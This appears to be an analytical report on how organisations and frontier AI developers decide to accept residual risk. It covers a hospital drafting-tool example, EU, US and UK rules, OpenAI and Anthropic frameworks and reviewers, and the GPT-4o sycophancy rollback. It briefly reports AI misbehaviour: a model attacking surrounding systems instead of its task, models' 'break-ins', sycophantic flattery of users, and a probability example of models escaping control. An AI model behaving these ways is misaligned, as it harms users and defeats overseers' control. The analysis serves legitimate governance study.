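Suppose the tool with the records link also discloses one patient's information to another patient's doctor 20 times a year, compared with five times when staff write the summaries. Most of these breaches injure nobody, so the table above does not count them. The tool causes 0.9 fewer serious harms and 15 more breaches. No calculation can show whether the tool or staff would be better until somebody decides how many breaches are as bad as one serious harm.

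The hospital can find the break-even point by dividing 15 by 0.9, which gives about 16.7. The tool does better overall only if one serious harm is worse than that many breaches. The managers may be unable to agree on exactly how many breaches are as bad as one serious harm, but they may easily agree that the number is well above 17. If they disagree about whether it is above or below the break-even point, their disagreement is about values, and more testing will not settle it.

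Converting everything into money gives a single total, but someone still has to choose the conversion rates, and readers of the total may not notice that choice. An organisation can instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm and refuse any project that exceeds one. This suits harms it does not want to trade off, such as much worse accuracy for patients who speak little English. But a project can fall just under every limit, so the risk owner still has to judge it as a whole.

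Developers of general-purpose models need this judgement more than the hospital does, because the risks they face are even less alike. Requiring a model to pass each risk category separately avoids comparing the risks, but a model that barely passes in four categories is more worrying than one that barely passes in one. A developer could at least require stronger evidence in each category as the number of narrow passes grows.

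### Weighing benefits and alternatives

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, allows a manufacturer to accept a residual risk that fails its own criteria if further safeguards are not practicable and evidence shows that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. If the evidence does not show this, the manufacturer can change the device or its intended use, but otherwise the risk remains unacceptable. The manufacturer may weigh benefits only after ruling out further safeguards, so it cannot use a large benefit to excuse the lack of a cheap safeguard.

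If the drafting tool saves doctors ten minutes a summary, it frees about 8,300 hours a year. The hospital should estimate this benefit as carefully as the harm. Some of the time may be saved because doctors read less, which is also the main source of danger.

The comparison should include options besides releasing the tool and doing nothing. Copying the medication list from the pharmacy system, for example, would probably remove most of the medication errors while keeping much of the time saved. A tool that is safer than the present arrangement may still be a poor choice if a much safer version would cost little more.

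For developers, the alternatives include what competitors do. OpenAI's advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already create. If a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms this, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to use a competitor's carelessness as an excuse, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

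### The signature, the conditions and the end date

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), a senior "authorising official" decides whether each US federal information system may operate. Staff give the official the system's security and privacy plans, the results of testing its safeguards, and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can take advice from anyone about the risk but cannot delegate the decision to accept it.

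The signed decision states its terms and conditions, and either an end date or a schedule for reviews. It may also list events that would reopen it. NIST wrote these rules for security and privacy, so they do not cover a wrong dose, but the hospital could use the same form.

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment, signed off by whoever accepts the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system only after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within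 30 days and reassess it every year.

Such a waiver is an acceptance of risk. An agency that skipped the testing without one would take the same risk, but nobody would know who had decided to take it or when to review it.

Conditions limit what the signer has agreed to. The hospital might accept the risk only on two wards, for patients who stayed on one ward throughout, and with a pharmacist checking the summaries afterwards. The hospital should be able to tell from its records whether staff are meeting each condition. It can't tell from records whether doctors read drafts carefully, but it can count the drafts they sign within ten seconds.

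A decision to accept residual risk needs both an end date and a list of events that reopen it. The list lets people respond quickly to changes that somebody foresaw and will notice. The end date makes people look again when reviewers have slowly become careless, or when something has happened that nobody thought to list. The date should fall before the evidence is likely to go out of date. If the hospital's supplier replaces its model about every nine months, a two-year acceptance would mostly cover models that the hospital never tested.

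### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal test of residual risk for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Paragraph 5, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires that the relevant residual risk from each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must also reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those they cannot eliminate, then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

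No provider has to meet this test yet. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which it published on 24 July. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The dates are now:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
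| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Paragraph 5 does not define "acceptable". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written during the legislative negotiations, argued that the Commission's draft was unworkable on this point. It supported amendments that would add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits to the judgement, with more involvement of the people affected and guidance from regulators. The adopted paragraph still requires the risk to be acceptable but mentions neither reasonableness nor benefits.

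This leaves a provider unsure whether a system's large benefits can justify accepting a risk. Under ISO 14971, a medical device manufacturer clearly may accept a risk on those grounds, within limits. The manufacturer must also set its method and criteria for evaluating the overall residual risk in advance, judge that risk in relation to the device's benefits, and tell users about significant risks that remain. A later article, *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, considers the role technical standards could play and calls for more guidance. The authorities have an extra 16 months before the first deadline to provide it.

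Data protection law requires an organisation to consult a regulator when the remaining risk is high. An organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first assess the effects. If the assessment shows a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts. European regulators interpret this phrase as a high risk that remains after safeguards, although it could also mean the risk before them. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond with written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can prohibit the use. If the hospital could not bring a high privacy risk down, it would have to consult the authority before starting, even if its medical director had signed off on the risk.

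Under Measure 4.2 of the code of practice, companies that have signed the code may develop, sell or use one of the most advanced general-purpose models only if they have determined that its large-scale risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, the company must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

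Under Measure 7.2, the company must tell the EU's AI Office what conditions would invalidate its justification, what safety margins it used, how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update its report.

Measure 7.6 gives other grounds for an update, such as new tools that extend what the model can do, or better tests that cast doubt on earlier ones. Serious incidents and near misses count even if they involve another company's similar model. A company that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

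### What OpenAI's procedure leaves open

OpenAI describes its procedure in two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the OpenAI governance framework of May 2026. Staff report on the model's abilities. If those abilities reach a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the residual risk and the limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

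The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision. The table compares this procedure with the steps at the start of the section:

| Step | What OpenAI specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify safeguards | Staff choose a measure and a minimum result for each | What the minimum results are |
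| Compare with the criterion | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk may remain |
| Combine risks | Staff review the tiers in each category | How to judge the total |
| Weigh benefits and alternatives | Advisers consider the risk from other companies' models | Whether benefits count, and how much |
| Sign | The chief executive or a designee | Who may be the designee |
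| Attach conditions | Advisers may propose a restricted release | What happens if OpenAI stops meeting a condition |
| Set an expiry date | Staff check every six months whether to update the EU report | Any date on which the acceptance ends |
| Name reopening events | Examples include greater abilities, riskier uses and serious incidents | Measured levels that would force a review |

OpenAI may settle some of these points in internal documents. It also does well to name the position that accepts the risk, separate advice from decision, and require a written justification that states the conditions under which it might fail. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisers' recommendation, which gives them some chance of noticing if the chief executive overruled it.

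The missing end date matters most in practice. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update a report, but the release continues whatever the outcome unless somebody decides otherwise. OpenAI also has a looser exception to the update requirement than the code does. The code excuses a company from an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, whereas OpenAI requires only that the capabilities have not "materially" changed. Giving an existing model access to new tools could therefore call for an update under the code but not, on a plain reading, under OpenAI's version.

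OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied the procedure to Astra, the first model it classified as "Critical", its highest tier, for cybersecurity abilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. It had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen the safeguards, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

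OpenAI reported in its announcement that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking in tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also backed up those refusals with filters and monitoring, but it did not report how many requests would get past all the layers together, the figure that bears on residual risk. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer systems in 56% of trials instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not state the number of trials. If there were 100, seeing no attempts would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3%, by the 3/n rule.

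OpenAI promised more detail in a later document, so the announcement is not its full case. But OpenAI was still testing the safeguards with a new round of attacks when it announced its conclusion. It did not say what result from those tests would have changed its decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether they could have delayed the release.

### An acceptance record for the hospital

The hospital's record can fit on two pages. The version below covers six months on two wards that discharge about 2,000 patients in that time, or 4% of the group's yearly total. Names, dates and some of the figures are invented.

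| Entry | What the hospital records |
|---|---|
| System | Discharge drafting tool, version 3.2, with the records link switched on |
| Decision | Accept the residual risk of use on Wards 4 and 7, for up to 2,000 summaries |
| Not covered | Other wards; patients who changed wards during their stay; questions to the tool about doses |
| Criterion | No more expected serious harm than when staff write the summaries |
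| Safeguards tested | Clinicians caught 36 of 40 planted errors (90%). The records link copied the right details in all 1,000 past cases tried |
| Safeguards not counted | Staff training, because nobody has measured its effect |
| Estimate for six months | 0.10 serious harms with the tool and 0.14 without it. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, 0.22 with the tool |
| Other harms | 0.8 privacy breaches with the tool and 0.2 without it |
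| Overall judgement | The tool will probably do less harm than staff do now. The risk owner considers one serious harm worse than 17 privacy breaches |
| Benefits | About 330 hours of doctors' time |
| Alternatives | Copying the medication list from the pharmacy system would be safer, but the system cannot supply it before September 2027 |
| Known doubts | Some doctors signed drafts within ten seconds. Night staff may catch fewer errors |
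| Dissent | The chief pharmacist wanted a check of every medication list before release. The risk owner chose a check soon after release, to measure how well doctors review |
| Conditions | A pharmacist audits every summary within one working day and corrects any error. The hospital plants 200 errors in drafts, and the software removes any that reviewers miss. Ward managers see a weekly count of signatures within ten seconds |
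| Risk owner | Dr A. Rahman, medical director, under a board resolution of 12 January 2027 |
| Valid | 1 February to 31 July 2027. Use stops on 31 July unless the risk owner signs a new record |
| Events that stop use the same day | An audited uncaught-error rate above 0.12%, twice the expected 0.06%; fewer than 166 of the 200 planted errors caught; a serious harm linked to the tool |
| Events that require a review within five working days | Two privacy breaches; a failure of the records link; a similar tool harming a patient elsewhere |
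| Changes that need a new record first | A new version of the model; use on another ward; an end to the pharmacist's audit |

Staff let errors through in 0.1% of their own summaries, so at the limit of 0.12% the tool is already doing worse than they do. The hospital could choose a lower limit, but two wards produce too few errors to distinguish between rates that are close together. The hospital expects 1.2 uncaught errors in 2,000 summaries. Two errors would be a rate of 0.10% and three would be 0.15%, so in practice the tool exceeds the limit if it makes three errors over the full six months. The hospital should also apply this three-error threshold to a partial count, rather than the percentage, because a single error among the first 100 summaries would already be a rate of 1%.

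Even then, the audit is unreliable. If the true rate stayed at 0.06%, the audit would have about a 12% chance of finding three or more errors and causing an unnecessary stop. If the rate doubled to 0.12%, the audit would have only a 43% chance of finding at least three, so it would miss the increase more often than not.

The planted errors detect a decline in reviewing more reliably. If drafts are as accurate as before but reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, the uncaught rate doubles, and there is about an 83% chance that reviewers catch fewer than 166 of the 200 planted errors. The chance of a false alarm when the catch rate is still 90% is well under 1%. The hospital should therefore also record the results every month and act early if the total is clearly heading below 166.

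One weakness of planted errors is that they might make reviewers more alert than usual. Only about one draft in 170 contains a real medication error, but with 200 errors planted among 2,000 drafts, reviewers would meet one in about every ten. In a 2005 experiment on searching images, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The hospital could plant fewer errors, which would be more realistic but give a less precise result. Keeping both the audit and the planted errors is sensible because they are unreliable for different reasons.

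The pharmacist's audit also makes the trial safer than ordinary use, because the pharmacist corrects many errors before they can hurt anyone. If the hospital extends the tool to all its wards without the audit, it cannot cite the absence of harm in the trial as proof that the remaining risk is acceptable. It would need to rely on the measured catch rate and sign a new record.

### How acceptances go wrong

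Assuming that an untested safeguard works can make a tool pass a risk limit it would otherwise fail. Suppose the hospital had set a limit of one serious medication harm a year, and the project team assumed that training would halve the number of errors reviewers miss. The estimate would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the tool would pass only because of that assumption. The estimate used for the decision should exclude a safeguard's effect until someone has measured it. The team can show the lower estimate separately as a reason to test the safeguard.

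Acceptances without an end date tend to stay in force after the evidence for them is out of date. The medical director might approve the tool for two wards, after which other wards ask for it, the supplier updates the model twice and the pharmacist's audit lapses. None of these steps feels like taking a large risk, but two years later the tool drafts 50,000 summaries a year under the original approval, which was for 2,000.

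Sometimes the person who signs lacks the authority to accept the risk. A project manager who can't stop the project or pay for another safeguard may sign because the form has a signature box and the launch is near. This is why the hospital's record cites the board resolution that gives the medical director authority. Whether that authority is enough when patients bear the risk is a separate question. A committee's approval can also be defective if each member assumes that someone else has checked the evidence, so one named person should be responsible for the decision.

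Organisations also accept risks without deciding to. A supplier might add an AI summary to software that a hospital already uses, and staff could rely on it for months before anyone asks for an assessment. An email saying that a tool will go live unless someone objects by Friday has a similar effect, because a busy doctor's silence counts as consent. The hospital can prevent this by stopping the use of any AI tool that lacks a current signed record, provided it can find out which AI features its suppliers have switched on.

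Even a formal system of waivers can decay into acceptance by default. In July 1985, after hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, NASA made the problem a constraint on launching. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that managers then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. There was no record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint, for Challenger's flight in January 1986, when the seal in one of its boosters failed.

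## Who may accept a risk that others bear

The hospital group gains about 8,300 hours of doctors' time a year if the drafting tool runs on every ward, but patients bear the risk of taking the wrong medicine because a summary named it. The medical director who signs the acceptance record answers for the decision but does not bear that risk. The gap between those who benefit and those who bear the risk is wider for a developer of general-purpose models. Its investors and customers gain from a release, while a cyberattack that the model made easier might hit a water company that has never used it.

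The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes between the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide whether to take it. A mountaineer plays all three roles. Hansson worries most about cases in which the people exposed neither benefit nor have a say, and the water company's customers could easily be in that position.

### When it is right to put other people at risk

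The simplest rule is to accept a risk if the total benefits exceed the total harms. The tool passes, because it causes an estimated 1.5 serious medication harms a year and staff cause 2.5. But some patients may do much worse than others within the same total. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 patients speak little English, and that the model makes more mistakes with their notes:

| Patients | Serious harms a year when staff write | Serious harms a year with the tool |
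|---|---|---|
| 5,000 who speak little English | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 45,000 others | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **1.5** |

The total falls by 40%, but the risk to the smaller group more than doubles. Someone who only adds up harms would approve the tool, but Hansson would not. He thinks each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from travel. The hospital could meet Hansson's condition by having staff write the 5,000 summaries themselves. It would lose a tenth of the time the tool saves, and total harms would fall further, to 1.15.

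The hospital could also ask for consent. A patient who wants a summary written by staff could ask for one with little inconvenience to anyone. But a developer can't ask everyone in the world whether they accept a slightly higher chance of an engineered pandemic. If a release required everyone's agreement, a single refusal would block it, and the same rule would block most roads and power stations.

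For risks like these, a public authority often decides on everyone's behalf, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive did when it set limits on the risk of death. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but they can't remove a chief executive. However, the authority may know too little or be too close to the industry, and it is accountable only to its own citizens.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including expert judgement, formal analysis and reliance on the risks that society has tolerated before, and found none of them adequate alone. They also argued that people accept options, not risks, so a risk that is tolerable when the only alternative is worse may be intolerable once a safer option exists. This matters for AI developers because they can release a model later or to fewer people,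 though they often describe the choice as releasing it or leaving the market to a careless rival.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The argument about rivals depends on the difference between absolute risk, the total, and marginal risk, the part that one release adds. Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally capable models that help with hacking, and neither has good safeguards. The figures are invented:

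| Models available | Serious cyberattacks expected each year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Only A's | 180 |
| Only B's | 180 |
| Both | 190 |

If A has already released its model, B's marginal risk is 10 attacks a year, because most attackers need only one model. The absolute risk after B's release is 190 attacks a year.

B's figure of 10 additional attacks depends on its choice of baseline. Compared with a world without either model, B's model adds 80. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several possible baselines for AI: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, a practice that is unusual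 in other industries. For example, a regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's maintenance rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

Transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones. Under a European principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. That comparison sets a minimum standard, whereas comparison with a careless rival gives a company a reason to do less.

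### When the argument from competitors holds

B's managers could say that their safeguards would cost a great deal and prevent at most 10 attacks a year, because anyone B turned away would use A's model. This argument is good if the facts support it, and strongest when A has published a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

Even then, this holds only if attackers know that A's model can help them and can easily switch to it. A downloadable model may need expensive computers, so an amateur might stay with B's chatbot. The two models must also be no more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths. An attacker might use one to find a flaw and the other to write a convincing email to an employee.

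The argument is weaker for accidents. Suppose a chatbot's bad health advice seriously harms one user in a million each year. If B attracts 50 million people who have never used a chatbot, it causes 50 more serious harms a year, whatever A does. The total stays the same only if B's users would otherwise have used an equally dangerous model.

It is weaker still for loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and point out that a second such model could double the probability of an escape. With ten such models, if their risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

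B must also establish what its competitor A's model can do, how good A's safeguards are, and how much total risk would rise if B relaxed its own safeguards. This is difficult because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate their models' abilities. Anthropic could not be sure what even its own Claude Opus 4 could do, so a confident judgement about another company's model needs unusually good evidence. B also has an incentive to conclude that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk, because safeguards cost money and delay releases.

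### What happens when every company uses it

A can make the same argument as B. Once both models are available, withdrawing either one alone would prevent only 10 attacks a year. Both companies are right about this, but together they have added 90 attacks a year. Their marginal risks add up to 20, so neither company counts the other 70 attacks.

According to Williams and colleagues, a model reached the "critical" threshold in Meta's first safety framework (February 2025) only if the catastrophe in question would not occur without that particular model. If two models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would strictly meet the threshold.

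Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that weakened its safeguards because of a rival might also find it harder to defend itself, because installing them showed that it foresaw the danger.

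Small increases in risk also accumulate. If 12 companies relax their safeguards one after another, each raising the total risk by 5% and calling that negligible, the total ends up about 80% higher. A single reckless company can have the same effect faster if the others cite it as a reason to relax their safeguards too.

Companies can reply that, in the example, B achieves almost nothing by holding back alone and may lose money and influence it could have used to make the industry safer. Anthropic makes this argument in the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it says that developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace. But a company that argues this way is claiming that its presence reduces risk, which is a much stronger claim than that it adds little, and it needs evidence. The argument also supports common rules, because A and B could prevent 90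 attacks instead of 10 if both installed effective safeguards.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for developers. A news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports the company's view that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds. It doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough to pass it, and competitors are most likely to disagree on these points.

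### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about rivals

By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting government authorities. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own absolute risk acceptable whatever others did.

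OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework. It added one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. The table compares that clause with Anthropic's policy of July 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules on rivals apply | The risk from the whole industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small share | A rival develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards |
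| What the company must disclose | How it compares with rivals, how that affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to obtain regulation | That it has lowered its requirements, with information to show that it is still more protective than the rival |
| What limits the company | It promises some safeguards whatever rivals do, such as filters against help with known biological weapons | Overall risk must not rise "meaningfully", and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
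| Who decides | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role | Company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |

OpenAI's limits are less strict than they look. In the example, B's release without safeguards raises the number of attacks from 180 to 190, nearly 6%. OpenAI's framework doesn't define "meaningfully", so it's unclear whether that would be allowed. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also weakens as the rival's safeguards get worse. If A's filters stop nothing, B can meet the requirement with filters that stop very little.

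The clause also weakens OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological weapons, because the safeguards a tier requires can be reduced even if the tier stays the same. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so this clause may change.

Anthropic puts more weight on disclosure. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. GovAI sees this as a way for the company to signal that the whole industry's risk has become unacceptable. Mowshowitz welcomes the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Such a frank statement would help governments and the public, but it would not make the release safer.

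Anthropic also makes some promises to delay. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automating research, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match them before going ahead. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in the case between these, which seems the most likely, where several companies are close together and one is careless.

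### Independent reviewers and what they may publish

An outside reviewer can check a company's reasoning without sharing in its profits. Anthropic's policy sets some good conditions for these reviewers. They must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. Their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see the risk report with almost nothing removed, comment publicly, and say whether the public version leaves out anything important to their disagreements.

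The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the report omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can request one at other times. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, but METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should request one next time.

Reviewers can criticise a release but cannot stop one. Their criticism may also come late, because Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. In May, METR published its criticism of the February report's section on automated research, when the public had already been using the model for months.

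Anthropic reportedly could have vetoed publication of that review. It let METR publish a judgement that the report's evidence was inadequate, which counts in its favour. But the power to veto does harm even when a company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid a veto and readers can't know whether other reviews were blocked.

METR (2026) handled a related problem well by publishing its original review beside the version it had updated to account for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommending that people read the original. An appendix explains the differences, so readers can see what changed after the company replied. They still have to trust METR on some points, because its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on material that Anthropic has not made public.

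Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff members now have access similar to an employee's, which the company compares to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Some redactions are necessary, since a report on biological weapons shouldn't explain how to make them. But Anthropic decides what to remove, and a sentence may be both commercially sensitive and the main evidence for a criticism. METR could reduce the problem by stating, for every redaction, whether the missing text affects its conclusions. Anthropic invited METR's embedded evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

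### What a board can add

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Trust. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision, the board and the Trust must also approve it. This makes more people responsible for the argument that a company is most tempted to misuse. However, the chief executive and the officer presumably judge whether marginal risk played a major role, so they could avoid needing that approval by giving other reasons.

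A board can overrule managers who are in a hurry, but it can't consent for patients or the public, because it belongs to the organisation that gains from the release. The hospital group could add two patients to the committee that advises its medical director, and they might well notice things doctors miss. No small group could represent everyone exposed to a frontier model in the same way.

### Whether developers should set the level themselves

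Developers have a serious case for keeping the decision about which risks to accept. They know how they trained a model, they have the results of tests that went wrong, and they employ many of the people who can interpret those results. If officials fixed an acceptable level of risk now, it might address the wrong danger within a year.

California's law on frontier AI lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

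This should produce better evidence, but checking a company's claims is different from deciding how much risk it may impose. A company could describe its risks accurately, follow its own framework exactly and still accept more risk than the public would. The state also needs its own experts to check the claims, and they are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI.

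The reply to the developers is that their expertise helps them estimate how likely a harm is, but not decide how much of it a stranger should have to bear. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, and still has to ask permission. Developers' knowledge of their own systems also has gaps, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins showed. If developers estimated the risk, outsiders checked the estimate and a public body set the limit, the decision would draw on developers' expertise without being left entirely to them.

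The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and puts the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first. Other gaps include the lack of powers to examine models and to halt their deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator, and companies are not obliged to act if it judges a model riskier than they do.

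Thresholds would be of limited use without those powers. Britain would also have trouble applying them, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. It could perhaps keep a model off the British market, but someone elsewhere could still use it to attack people in Britain. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure in 2027.

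A government that wants economic growth, or a lead over another country, may accept more risk than its citizens would. But a limit that a government sets is still easier to challenge than one that a company sets, provided the government publishes its reasons.

The United States has set deadlines for auditors and controls, but not yet for a level of risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could then confirm that a company's controls work as described even though nobody outside the company has decided whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

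## How the form of assessment has affected release decisions

A company can publish a risk assessment and a release decision on the same day even if the assessment played no part in the decision. The form of an assessment affects a decision only if presenting the same facts another way would probably have led to a different choice. Outsiders rarely know enough to judge this. OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is an exception, because the company explained which evidence it had followed and which it had overruled.

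### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before launch:

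- The update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, thought that it "felt" slightly off. Their main worry was its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
- No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

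OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags" of its testers. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The measured results were weaker evidence than they seemed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its A/B tests also count these ratings, so a model trained with that reward will tend to do well in them. Suppose 10,000 users compare the two versions and 55% prefer the new one. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so users almost certainly do prefer it, but the result doesn't show whether its advice is good for them.

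OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and did not yet treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch.

The testers' evidence had weaknesses too. A feeling that a model is "slightly off" is hard to act on. If someone had turned it into a specific claim, such as "the model agrees with users who are wrong", staff could have tested it quickly. OpenAI also did not report how often its testers had doubted updates that turned out to be fine. If they doubted most updates, their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

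Even so, the form of the evidence probably changed this decision, since OpenAI itself says that favourable measurements outweighed an unmeasured concern. The form did not cause the model's sycophancy, which OpenAI initially attributed to a combination of training changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can block a launch based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to announce even small updates, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model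 first. The new rule gives testers' concerns more weight, but somebody still has to decide which concerns are serious enough to stop a launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

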